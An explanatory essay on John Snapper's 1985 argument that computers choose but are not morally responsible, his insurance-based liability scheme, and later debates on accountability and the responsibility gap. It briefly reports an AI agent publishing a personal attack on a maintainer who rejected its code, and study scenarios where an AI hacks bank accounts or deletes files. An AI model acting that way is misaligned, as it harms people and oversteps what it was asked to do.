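# John W. Snapper on responsibility for computer errors, and the later debate on AI accountability

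## What did Snapper argue about computers and responsibility?

"Responsibility for Computer-Based Errors", a 1985 article by the philosopher John W. Snapper, deals with cases in which a computer gives an answer that hurts somebody, even though competent people designed it and it runs as they intended. Snapper argued that the computer makes a deliberate choice in such cases but is not morally responsible for it. He also proposed that courts hold the computer liable for damages, which insurance would pay. This outline comes from Kari Gwen Coleman's summary of the article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility*.

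MYCIN, a medical program of the period, shows how a computer can err even when it is well programmed and properly used. It advised doctors on drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections, often before anyone had firmly identified the bacterium. As James Moor described it in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the program asked for laboratory results, allergies and the site of the infection, applied more than 200 rules based on the criteria experts use, and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, and even experts disagreed about some of the right answers. Even if every rule is sensible and the doctor types everything in correctly, the recommended drug may not work against a patient's unusual infection.

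Lawyers and philosophers find this case awkward because of how they usually think about fault. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, which Coleman sets out, a person is at fault for a harm if their act caused it, they made harm inappropriately likely (on purpose or through negligence), and the harm that occurred was of the kind they had made likely. Many people helped to cause the MYCIN patient's injury, but none of them made harm inappropriately likely. A court that requires fault therefore has nobody to hold liable, and the patient bears the loss unless the law imposes strict liability, which does not require proof of fault.

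Snapper is now associate professor emeritus at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Illinois Tech's *John Snapper* page lists a Chicago doctorate in philosophy and interests ranging from software ethics to the history of scepticism since classical Greece. His article appeared in October 1985 in a special issue of the journal *Metaphilosophy* on computers and ethics. The journal's editor, Terrell Ward Bynum, recalls in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* that he launched an essay competition in 1983 to fill the issue, which became the best-selling one in the journal's history. Moor's "What Is Computer Ethics?" was the lead article. Carl Mitcham's 1995 bibliography, *Computers, Information and Ethics*, lists the other main articles as Deborah G. Johnson's on owning programs, Snapper's and William Bechtel's on responsibility, and Dan Lloyd's on artificial intelligence and human values.

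The same year, Snapper and Johnson published an anthology, *Ethical Issues in the Use of Computers*. Most of its articles on responsibility were about liability, according to *Computer Ethics 1985* (2020), a Joho the Blog post by a former philosophy professor who had taught from the book. They included Feinberg on fault, Moor's 1979 essay and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on the meaning of the word "responsibility".

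### The senses of "responsible"

Hart separated the senses of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer reprints in *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain's role made him responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. He blamed the winter storms, and a storm can also be responsible in this causal sense. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacity to answer for them. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

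A computer can be causally responsible for an injury, just as a storm can. Moral responsibility, by contrast, means deserving blame or praise for what one did. Legal liability is a legal duty to pay or make good for a harm, whether or not one deserves blame. Accountability, which Hart does not treat as a separate category, is the obligation to come forward and answer for a harm.

Moor had written that computers are causally responsible for their decisions, but not legally or morally responsible: "One cannot sue a computer." Snapper agreed about moral responsibility but reopened the question of legal responsibility. In a review of the *Metaphilosophy* issue titled *Computer Ethics*, Bruce Sesnovich (1986) quotes the passage in which Snapper asks whether lawmakers would be wise to make the computer itself "legally liable for harm".

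### The argument in steps

Coleman compresses the moral half of the article into two sentences. Spelled out, with the links that her summary leaves implicit, it runs like this:

1. A programmer's control over a program, and so over its output, does not stop the computer from making a deliberate choice.
2. A computer cannot take the appropriate attitude to its decisions. It cannot, for example, regret them.
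3. If the maker of a decision is incapable of that attitude, the decision is not voluntary.
4. Nobody is morally responsible for a decision that is not voluntary.
5. So a computer is not morally responsible for its decisions.

Snapper accepted that computers make choices and denied only that those choices are voluntary. Other philosophers conceded less. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, whose 1992 paper Coleman also covers, held that computers have no intentionality at all (their states are not genuinely about anything), so the question of blame never arises.

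Coleman reports Snapper's conclusion about the programmer but not his reasons for it. Moor's essay, which Snapper anthologized, contains an argument that would support it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead and scored each possible position with a formula whose terms stood for features of the board. It adjusted the weights of those terms by playing many games, sometimes against itself. It began as a poor player and eventually beat a champion. Samuel wrote the learning method but did not pick the moves. Moor thought it natural to say that the computer picked them, because it found the options, evaluated them and selected one. He answered the objection that people merely use computers to make decisions by pointing out that Americans use a president to make decisions, and the president is still a decision maker.

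This works better for Samuel's program than for MYCIN, whose rules people wrote one by one. There a programmer with enough patience could have worked out each answer in advance. Still, nobody had done so for this patient, and a teacher who has taught a student every rule the student knows does not thereby make the student's decisions. (Learning programs are the ones that Andreas Matthias had in mind in 2004 when he wrote of a "responsibility gap".)

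### Does Aristotle support it?

Snapper's argument depends mainly on the step from regret to voluntariness. Coleman reports that he based this step on an Aristotelian analysis of moral responsibility. Sesnovich, evidently surprised, also noted that the article draws on the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The relevant chapters are at the start of Book III, and they raise problems for Snapper's argument.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an act voluntary when its "moving principle" is in the agent and the agent is aware of the particular circumstances. An act is not voluntary if it is compelled, meaning that its cause lies outside the agent, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries a man off. Nor is it voluntary if the agent is ignorant of the particulars, such as what he is doing or to whom. Aristotle treats choice as a kind of voluntary action that requires deliberation, so children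 and animals act voluntarily but do not choose. Snapper attributes to the computer a decision that is deliberately chosen but not voluntary, which Aristotle's account rules out because everything chosen is voluntary.

Regret does not give Snapper's argument the support it needs, either. Aristotle uses regret to classify acts that people do through ignorance. If I harm someone unknowingly and am pained by it afterwards, I acted involuntarily. If I feel no regret, he puts me in a separate class, "not voluntary". In both cases, ignorance keeps the act from being voluntary. A burglar who plans and knowingly commits a theft has acted voluntarily, even if he never regrets it. Snapper also cannot claim that the programmer compels the computer, as wind might carry a person off, because he has just argued that the programmer's control leaves the computer free to choose.

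What could he say? The replies that follow are reconstructions. I do not mean that Snapper gave them.

A limited defense of the phrase "chosen but not voluntary" appeals to ignorance. One of Aristotle's examples is someone who gives a man a draught to save him and in fact kills him. The giver chose to administer the draught but did not choose to kill. Similarly, MYCIN selected the wrong drug because it lacked a fact about the patient. A doctor who made the same mistake would be distressed, so the doctor's act would be involuntary. The computer cannot be distressed, so its act would be "not voluntary", the label Aristotle reserves for agents who act in ignorance and feel no distress. The same event can therefore be chosen under one description and not voluntary under another. But this defense also excuses the doctor, since it applies to anyone's honest mistake, and it does not cover decisions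 a computer makes with all the facts.

A better reply starts from Aristotle's definition of choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". Computers are fairly good at the deliberation. Aristotle describes someone who takes an end as given, looks for the easiest and best means to it, works back step by step to something that can be done now, and drops any line that proves impossible. This could describe a search procedure. But computers lack the desire. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, but does want the patient to recover, and is pained when the patient dies. On this reading, the computer's incapacity for regret is a symptom of its lack of desire, because if no outcome could ever distress it, it never wanted one outcome over another. Its decisions therefore fall short of full Aristotelian choice. They also lack the inner source of movement that makes the acts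 of animals voluntary, though animals have only appetite and do not deliberate.

This preserves the conclusion and applies to every decision a computer makes. It also distinguishes the computer from the burglar, who feels no regret but could. However, it requires reading "deliberate choice" as something like "selection after deliberation", which makes Snapper's opening claim weaker than it sounds. A critic can also still ask why blame should require desire or regret. The capacity Hart had in mind consists of understanding what the rules require, reasoning about what to do in light of them, and controlling one's conduct accordingly. Regret is not on that list, so someone who thinks the list is complete will want to know which item on it the computer lacks.

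### The insurance scheme

According to Coleman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Snapper wanted arrangements under which computers would be liable civilly but not criminally. He presumably set this limit because a civil court can order payment without finding that anyone deserves blame, so a computer could be liable for damages even if it is not morally responsible.

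The scheme was modeled on doctors' malpractice insurance. Someone takes out a policy on the computer system, and the policy pays when the system injures a person and a court orders reparations or a fine. Coleman counts compensation for the injured person as the virtue of the scheme. Claims also raise the premium, which gives the people who must pay it a reason to improve the system. Coleman does not say who those people would be. They might be the manufacturer, the hospital that runs the program or the doctors who consult it, and the choice affects how well the scheme works.

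An example with invented figures shows the mechanism. A hospital's advice program makes 20,000 recommendations a year, and one in 2,000 does harm for which a court would award damages, on average $150,000. The insurer expects to pay out

20,000 × 1/2,000 × $150,000 = $1.5 million a year

and adds 20% for its costs and profit.

| Invented figures | Before | After halving the errors |
|---|---|---|
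| Harmful errors a year | 10 | 5 |
| Expected payout | $1,500,000 | $750,000 |
| Annual premium | $1,800,000 | $900,000 |
| Premium per recommendation | $90 | $45 |

A $2 million repair that halves the error rate saves $900,000 a year, so it pays for itself in a little over two years (ignoring interest). Whoever pays the premium can work this out without knowing who, if anyone, was at fault for the errors.

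These figures depend on three conditions. First, the premium has to follow the record of the particular system. If the insurer charges every hospital the same, a hospital that improves its system saves almost nothing. Second, injured people have to claim. If only one in five does, the premium falls to $360,000, halving the errors saves just $180,000, and the $2 million repair takes eleven years to recover its cost. Third, the payer needs some influence over the software. A hospital cannot rewrite a program that belongs to its supplier, though it can threaten to buy another. People might also use a policy on the machine to avoid accountability themselves. Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, counted blaming the computer among four barriers to accountability.

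### Bechtel's disagreement, and Snapper in 1998

In the article printed directly after Snapper's, William Bechtel went further on the moral question. He adapted Daniel Dennett's idea of an intentional system, which is roughly anything whose behaviour we can explain by crediting it with beliefs and desires. Coleman reports that Bechtel concluded computers could have intentional states and so could be responsible for their decisions. In a passage Sesnovich quotes, Bechtel wrote that once a computer is in an environment and adapts its responses to it, we seem to have everything we take into account when we hold human beings responsible. People would still "bear responsibility for preparing these systems to take responsibility".

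"Everything" is too strong, because we do take account of whether a person is capable of remorse, and Samuel's program adapted to its opponents without anyone thinking it deserved credit for the win. Bechtel later moved some way towards this point. In a footnote to *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks* (1996), he allowed that whether switching off an AI system would punish it depends partly on whether the system has interests. He then simply assumed that researchers would build agents with motivational states. On the better reading of Snapper, the computers of 1985 lacked such states. So Snapper and Bechtel may have disagreed more about what engineers could build than about what blame requires.

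Snapper and Bechtel differed more plainly over the responsibility of the people behind the machine. In another footnote to his 1996 article, Bechtel reports the philosopher Larry May's suggestion that designers who knowingly build unpredictable agents are like people who get drunk, whom we blame for getting drunk. Aristotle also blames them for this and mentions double penalties. Bechtel preferred to compare designers with parents, who are not to blame for what their grown children do if they brought them up as well as they could. Likewise, designers who took due precautions would not be to blame. Under Snapper's scheme, whoever pays the premium feels the cost of the error even when the precautions were perfect.

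Snapper returned to the subject in 1998, in a chapter called *Responsibility for computer-based decisions in health care*. According to its published summary, the chapter describes a model in which the computer "emerges as an agent" that people can deem responsible for certain kinds of error, and Snapper argues for "spreading responsibility and diversifying duty" in a way that avoids puzzles about what caused a harm and which risks were foreseeable. Coleman's account of the 1985 article stresses better machines and compensation for victims, whereas the chapter aims to get clinicians to use machines that already help with decisions appropriately.

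The summary uses "responsible" without specifying which of Hart's senses is meant. It justifies giving computers responsibility and duties for certain actions on the practical ground that this will maximise the social good that comes from wider use of decision support. This reason for assigning duties does not require a machine that deserves blame, so the summary does not retract the moral conclusion of 1985. The reasoning is probably that a doctor who carries the whole liability for following a program's advice is safer not using the program, even when its advice is better than the doctor's own judgement.

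## Does holding the machine liable let people off?

Under Snapper's scheme, an injured patient could collect damages without anyone explaining the error or admitting fault. In a 1996 article, Nissenbaum warned that as computers took over more of society's work, there would be more harms that nobody stepped forward to answer for. Her reasoning supports an objection to Snapper's scheme, though she may not have made it herself. PhilArchive lists his article among her references, but that doesn't show what she thought of it.

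### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum and three co-authors later restated the argument in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). It starts from Feinberg's account of blame, which requires both causation and fault. With computers, the person who causes the harm is often not the person at fault. Coleman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the typical case, in which a designer made the faulty decision but a user set off the harm.

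One of the four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described is "many hands", the difficulty of telling who caused a harm when many people helped make the system. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate parts of a program, the program relies on other people's software, and the fault may lie in the hardware.

Programmers call bugs inevitable, "natural hazards of any substantial system", which makes a design mistake seem like a natural event that nobody caused. Without clear standards of negligence, it is hard to tell unavoidable errors from careless work. What counts as negligence also changes, because an error that was once unavoidable becomes negligent after someone invents a tool that catches it.

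Under "ownership without liability", a company can be to blame for a harm without having to answer for it. Software companies claimed strong property rights in their programs but disclaimed responsibility for what the programs did, often in a licence that the buyer accepted by opening the packet.

The other barrier is the computer as scapegoat. It matters most for Snapper, because he proposed to make the computer the liable party.

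### The scapegoat and the bullet

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) recounts how Stanford Medical Center drew up a priority list for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses, while some administrators and remote workers made the list. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". Protesting residents chanted "Algorithm sucks". But people choose the criteria an algorithm uses to rank staff, and people decide whether to follow the ranking.

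Coleman collects several reasons why such explanations succeed. The computer is often the last cause before the harm, while its designers are far away. It does a job once done by a person who could be blamed for doing it badly. People also credit it with intentions, especially when it talks to them like a person, and they expect so much of it that they feel let down when it fails. Once they have blamed it, they see no need to look further, and so, in Nissenbaum's words, "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated".

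She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is an active cause of the death, but it is not to blame because it has no intentions, and someone who blames it has stopped looking for the person who fired it.

The comparison with a bullet explains why blaming a computer is a mistake, but it explains less well why people do it. Nobody is tempted to blame a bullet, which never weighed any options or took over anyone's job. Snapper thought that computers do make deliberate choices, so on his view the two cases differ. His disagreement with Cooper and colleagues is small, though. They allow that a system "may even be said to make a choice", and deny only that it does so with the deliberate intention that moral agency requires. Snapper also denied that computers are morally responsible. The remaining dispute is whether a court should still name the machine as liable.

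### Paying and answering

Nissenbaum also wanted victims to receive compensation without having to prove fault. In a 1994 article that Coleman quotes, she recommended strict liability for defective consumer software and for software "whose impact on society and individuals is great". According to Cooper and colleagues, strict liability shifts the cost from the victim to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which gives that party a reason to take extraordinary care. Snapper's scheme has much the same aims.

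The 1994 article also advises readers to "[k]eep accountability distinct from liability to compensate". Compensation makes up for the victim's loss, but it does not establish what went wrong, who made which decision or whether the same thing will happen again. Cooper and colleagues borrow a fuller account of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. He holds that an accountable party must explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", such as a regulator or an oversight committee, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions.

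Suppose that a program injures a patient, a court finds the program liable and the insurer pays. The manufacturer might never appear in court, and the program cannot take its place. MYCIN could display the rules behind its advice, but not the reasons its developers chose those rules or the hospital relied on them. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues argue more generally in *No One to Blame* (2026) that an accountable party must be able to justify its conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. One expert they interviewed compared an AI to a dog whose owner is sued when it bites someone.

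This objection also partly applies to strict liability, because a manufacturer can pay under that rule without admitting anything. That is presumably why Nissenbaum recommended strict liability but also insisted on distinguishing accountability from liability. Still, a court can at least question a manufacturer.

A defender of Snapper can reply that even when the judgment is against the machine, people pay for it through the premium, so they have a reason to find out what went wrong. Somebody also has to take out the policy, so every insured machine can be traced to at least one person or company. And holding the machine liable doesn't have to excuse anyone at fault, since a patient could claim on the policy and still sue a careless programmer.

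Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that courts should be able to sanction an AI agent directly when nobody can find its owner, and that some agents should be required to have registered capital or insurance. In one version, the courts would also pursue the human operator if they could find one. The precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it if the owners do not come to defend it. The threat of losing the ship can bring owners forward, but they have less to lose if an insurer will pay.

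Their other precedent shows how such a scheme could go wrong. Roman slave owners could give a slave a separate fund to trade with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. If a machine's insurance policy worked the same way and covered $1 million, a patient with losses of $3 million would be left $2 million short, however careless the manufacturer had been. Machine liability (making the computer system itself the liable party, with insurance or a fund to pay) lets people off only if it replaces their own liability instead of adding to it.

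Snapper's argument is stronger when nobody was at fault, which is the situation he wrote about. Nissenbaum also allowed for such cases. She held that people should presume someone is accountable unless careful consideration shows that the malfunction was "no one's fault". Then there is no fault to admit, and a search for a culprit would end with the patient uncompensated or an innocent person blamed.

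But someone has to find out whether competent people built the program and used it properly, and a scheme that pays either way takes away the victim's main reason to demand an inquiry. Nissenbaum's case is stronger before an inquiry, when no one yet knows the answer. It is also stronger for harms that the law does not yet recognise, because the insurer has nothing to pay if no court will award damages. Cooper and colleagues count some kinds of manipulation and automated discrimination among these harms.

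### When errors are part of the design

In 2022 Nissenbaum and her co-authors concluded that machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data, raises all four barriers. Separate groups may define the task, collect the data, train the model and monitor it, and many start from a general-purpose model that another company built. Owners cite trade secrets to keep auditors out. Nissenbaum and her co-authors also use the phrase "the human user as scapegoat" for cases where a company blames customers for misusing a confusing or misleadingly described product. Their example is accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

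The excuse that bugs are inevitable has become harder to dismiss. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection program that is right 94% of the time, both in testing and in use. If clinics run 10,000 images through it, they should expect about 600 wrong readings. When a patient complains of a missed cancer, the developers can reply that the program is performing as promised. They have a point, because some error is normal in machine learning. Engineers even distrust a model that scores 100%, since it has probably fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones.

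The paper answers that people made the decisions behind the 6%. They picked the data and the measure of success, and they judged that 94% was good enough to release. Chance plays a part, since changing the order of the training examples can alter how well a tumour detector works, but people chose a method that depends on chance. If nobody accepts the developers' excuse that a particular misreading was a bug, the developers can say instead that the system as a whole met its specification.

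People can stop accepting excuses of this kind. Many researchers came to expect engineers to correct discriminatory outputs, though they could have treated these outputs as an unavoidable result of biased data.

Statistical errors suit Snapper's scheme unusually well because an insurer can estimate how many patients will get a wrong reading and charge accordingly, even though nobody can predict which patients they will be. But patients still cannot tell from the premium who decided that 94% accuracy was enough.

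*No One to Blame* presents a harder case, in which an AI agent's operator remained unidentified for more than a week. The agent, which ran on the open-source system OpenClaw, submitted code to a widely used software library. When a maintainer of the library rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, and about a quarter of the online comments that the maintainer saw took the agent's side. Compulsory insurance would have helped, provided that operators actually took it out, and learning the policyholder's name might have mattered more to the maintainer than receiving a payout.

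### Where mock jurors put the machine's share

In principle, a machine and a person can both be liable. But people may judge one another less harshly when they can blame a machine, and several experiments offer evidence on this.

In the first of her studies, Joo asked 180 people to divide responsibility for incidents based on real cases. On average they gave the AI about 8%, the programmer 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one, while the programmer's share did not fall significantly. This result is only a correlation, and because the shares had to add up to 100%, a larger share for the AI always meant a smaller share for someone else.

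Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, avoided the first problem by having people rate each party separately from 0 to 100. In their story, a user tells an AI to make money and it hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, a similar group rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's causal rating but not the AI's. So adding another party can reduce the role people assign to a person, but people do not simply clear everyone else once they have blamed a machine.

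Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a study that more closely resembled a trial. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, which produced 398 records. Participants first learned what counts as legally relevant fault. In phase one they divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its "deployer", the company that offers it. In phase two they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again without it. In phase three they learned the rules for converting fault into money, and a calculator showed them what their percentages meant for each party.

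Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one of them. Participants assigned it some fault in 97 of the 389 records, most often in the two stories in which the company had contributed to the harm (about 40% and 37% of records, against 16% and 10% in the others). That looks like scapegoating, although in one of those two stories the AI had deleted the files.

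Three participants who agreed in phase one about a leaked manuscript show what could happen to the AI's share in phase two:

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one, all three participants | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Phase two, first participant | 10 | 55 | 35 | excluded |
| Phase two, second participant | 12 | 47 | 41 | excluded |
| Phase two, third participant | 25 | 30 | 45 | excluded |

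The first gave the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. The second roughly scaled up everyone's share. The third shifted fault from the company to the victim and the user.

If the company ought to absorb the AI's entire share, blame "leaked" to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 records (73%). If scaling up is acceptable, it leaked in 26 of the 95 records where the calculation is possible (27%). Which figure is right depends on whether a company should answer for everything its system does, and the experiment cannot settle that.

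For Nissenbaum's side, the results confirm that many people blame the machine even after a lesson on legal fault. They also show that removing the machine from the list does not reliably lead people to blame the company behind it instead. For Snapper's side, they show that excluding the machine can reduce the money a victim recovers. If the manuscript's author lost $100,000 and the law deducted the author's own share of fault, the author could recover $90,000 under the third participant's phase-one figures, provided that an insurer paid the AI's 15%. Under the phase-two figures, the author would recover $75,000.

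Nguyen and colleagues propose a different remedy, under which a victim could collect the full award from any company or user who was careless in deploying or using the AI. They acknowledge that this would not help in the 23 records where blame moved only to the victim.

The experiment did not test an insured machine, since nobody told the participants that a policy would pay the AI's share. Every participant could blame the AI in phase one, so the results cannot show how much of its 15% would otherwise have gone to the company. Phase three offers weak evidence about the effect of money. Among participants who learned a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payout, only 10 of 258 records crossed the critical threshold, against 3 of 131 in the comparison group. But those rules divided a bill among people, and jurors might think differently about a machine with its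 own insurance.

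## Is the "responsibility gap" the problem Snapper described?

Snapper wrote about well-made computers that err, and the medical programs of his day followed rules that people had written. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn will do harm that nobody had enough control over to deserve the blame. He called such cases the responsibility gap. Both were concerned with accidents that carelessness doesn't explain, but they differed about what causes them and what the law can do about them.

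### Control and the operating manual

Matthias begins with the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. A machine's manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do in normal use. A person who switches the machine on therefore knows what to expect and accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns the house down with one is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

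A machine that learns in use upsets this arrangement. Its behavior depends partly on what happens to it after the sale, so the manufacturer cannot describe it in advance, and the operator never gains the control that a manual would have provided. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either responsible. He also thought society would not give up such machines, because fixed programs cannot handle tasks like traffic control and planetary exploration.

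One of Snapper's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. During a week-long conference on one floor, it can learn to leave idle cars waiting there. Suppose the system keeps an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also cannot rule out such errors, because the software finds better routines by trying some that turn out to be worse.

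Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. The footnote is still a large concession, because the manufacturer does control the decision to sell a machine that learns by making mistakes.

He describes the programmer's role as changing gradually from "coder" to "creator of software organisms". A coder writes every instruction and can find and correct a faulty one. The programmer of an expert system like MYCIN no longer controls the order in which the program applies its rules, but can still read and change them. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that people cannot read, so they have to test it to find out what it will do. If it keeps learning while in use, earlier tests may no longer predict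 what it will do. In genetic programming, a simulated process of variation and selection produces the program, and the designer writes none of its code. An autonomous agent may also act where its creator cannot see it, so nobody notices a fault in time to intervene.

### Well-made programs that err

Matthias wrote of conventional programming, "Errors are always errors of the programmer, not errors of the program". He thought expert systems posed no great problem either, because people can inspect the stored rules and correct them. Snapper's case is a counterexample, because a programmer who inspected MYCIN's rules before it recommended the wrong drug could have found nothing to correct.

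Matthias's lung-cancer example also fits Snapper's account better than his own. A program learns to recognise cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms, which can cause healthy patients great distress and expense. Matthias says that the programmer did the best anyone could and so is not responsible. That seems right, but loss of control is not the reason, since the designers knew that there would be false alarms and preferred them to missed cancers. A program with hand-written rules and the same error rates would raise the same question about responsibility.

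Snapper's problem is therefore wider than Matthias's, because it covers any well-made program that errs, whether or not it learns. Matthias adds a reason to expect many more such cases and explains why the makers of learning machines cannot promise to eliminate the errors.

Matthias says in his first footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, and he concludes that the manufacturer can be neither morally responsible nor liable. Snapper's solution depends on separating the two. It may be unjust to blame manufacturers for what they could not control, but it does not follow that making them pay is unjust. Strict liability already makes manufacturers of some products pay for harm regardless of fault, and Matthias himself notes that the legal side of the elevator case depends on each country's product liability law.

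He mentions insurance only in a footnote. In his example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, so society bears the cost and can share it out through taxes and insurance. Snapper wanted insurance to make the machines better as well as to share the cost.

In another footnote, Matthias considers the reply that elevators are at least statistically predictable; for example, 97% of them might run within 1% of their best performance. He rejects this because a statistic can't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. The reply does fail to settle who is to blame, but such statistics are enough for an insurer to set a premium.

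Matthias also asks a different question from Snapper's. Snapper applied Aristotle's conditions for a voluntary act to the computer. Matthias applies similar conditions, knowledge and free choice, to the people around it, and says that whether machines are really intelligent is irrelevant to his question. But there would be no gap if the machine itself could deserve the blame, so his argument depends on Snapper's conclusion that it cannot, though not necessarily on Snapper's reasons.

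### Who cited Snapper?

Matthias lists neither Snapper nor Nissenbaum among his references. PhilArchive counts only four works that cite Snapper's article, against 15 for Bechtel's and 154 for Moor's in the same journal issue. Nissenbaum's 1996 article and Coleman's 2004 encyclopedia entry both cite Snapper's article. But in July 2012 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy published a new entry by Merel Noorman under the same title as Coleman's. The bibliography in its February 2023 revision includes Bechtel's 1985 article but not Snapper's.

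Matthias's idea, by contrast, has spread widely. FAU's *Beyond Responsibility*, the announcement of a workshop at a German university in April 2026, says that "few ideas have gained as much traction" in the philosophy and ethics of AI. Where recent writers on the gap resemble Snapper, it is most likely because they were working on a similar problem.

### Answering without fault

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver still owes the child's parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident. It would be callous of him to call the accident bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him.

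Kiener's general rule is that people must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who has reason to take the children to the beach today, but fails to, then has reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologising. Similarly, the driver had a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians, and now that he has hit one, answering to the family is part of the next best thing. Kiener considers this the best explanation of what the driver owes, but not a conclusive argument.

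Kiener then applies the rule to a self-driving car. Carol designed its software to speed up when the road is clear, but the software sometimes misreads a brief gap in fog. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. According to him, Carol, Dan and any testers, designers and consultants who contributed must all answer for it. Some may have a stronger obligation than others, but each has one, however many contributors there are. This creates a practical problem, because victims cannot question everyone, and it would be unfair to pick out a few people arbitrarily.

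Kiener's argument bears on what Matthias meant by responsibility. Matthias allowed that it could mean either being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs or being a fitting target for reactions such as resentment and praise. He required control for both. The lorry driver case suggests that someone can have a duty to explain without having controlled the outcome. In the elevator case, the engineers can explain why they chose trial-and-error learning, and the building's manager can explain why the building uses it. The passengers also influenced what the elevator learned, but they had no duty to prevent delays and so have nothing to answer for.

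This closes a gap in accountability but not the gap in blame. Kiener replies that once people answer properly for harms, it is unclear why anyone would also need blame, unless the answers reveal a fault. He seems to be right about accidents that really were nobody's fault, because there is no gap in blame when nobody deserves it.

Kiener and Snapper use regret differently. Williams's driver feels what Williams called "agent-regret", sorrow at having caused harm, whether or not one did wrong. Kiener thinks it may be fitting for Carol and Dan to feel it too. But he bases their duty to answer on what they caused and what they had to guard against, so a driver who felt nothing would still owe the parents an answer. Snapper made the capacity for regret a condition of moral responsibility. The two positions are compatible, since the people behind a machine can regret its errors even if the machine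 cannot.

In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener assumed that some gaps exist and asked whether people could close them by declaring themselves responsible. He later wrote that the strongest objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. If many people already have to answer, a volunteer lets others hold one person answerable without making an unfair choice, and does not create responsibility.

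### Which gap?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps and say that Matthias dealt only with the gap in culpability. They add that such gaps do not require machine learning, because bureaucracies and companies can produce them too, which supports Snapper's choice of starting point. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), describes a European Commission report that includes a separate gap in compensation. This is the one that Snapper's insurance would fill most directly:

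| Gap | What is missing | What Snapper's insurance would do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nothing |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions, such as a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program | Nothing directly |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to the public when private contractors supply the software | Nothing directly |
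| Active responsibility | Designers and users who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Give whoever pays the premium a financial motive |
| Compensation | Someone to pay the victim | Pay |

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that if a new law fills a gap, the gap must have existed. By that reasoning, Snapper described a gap, because he proposed a change in the law to fill it.

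Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think that some gaps in culpability are acceptable. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as they can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this argument assumes we already know what reasonable care means for AI, which people still dispute.

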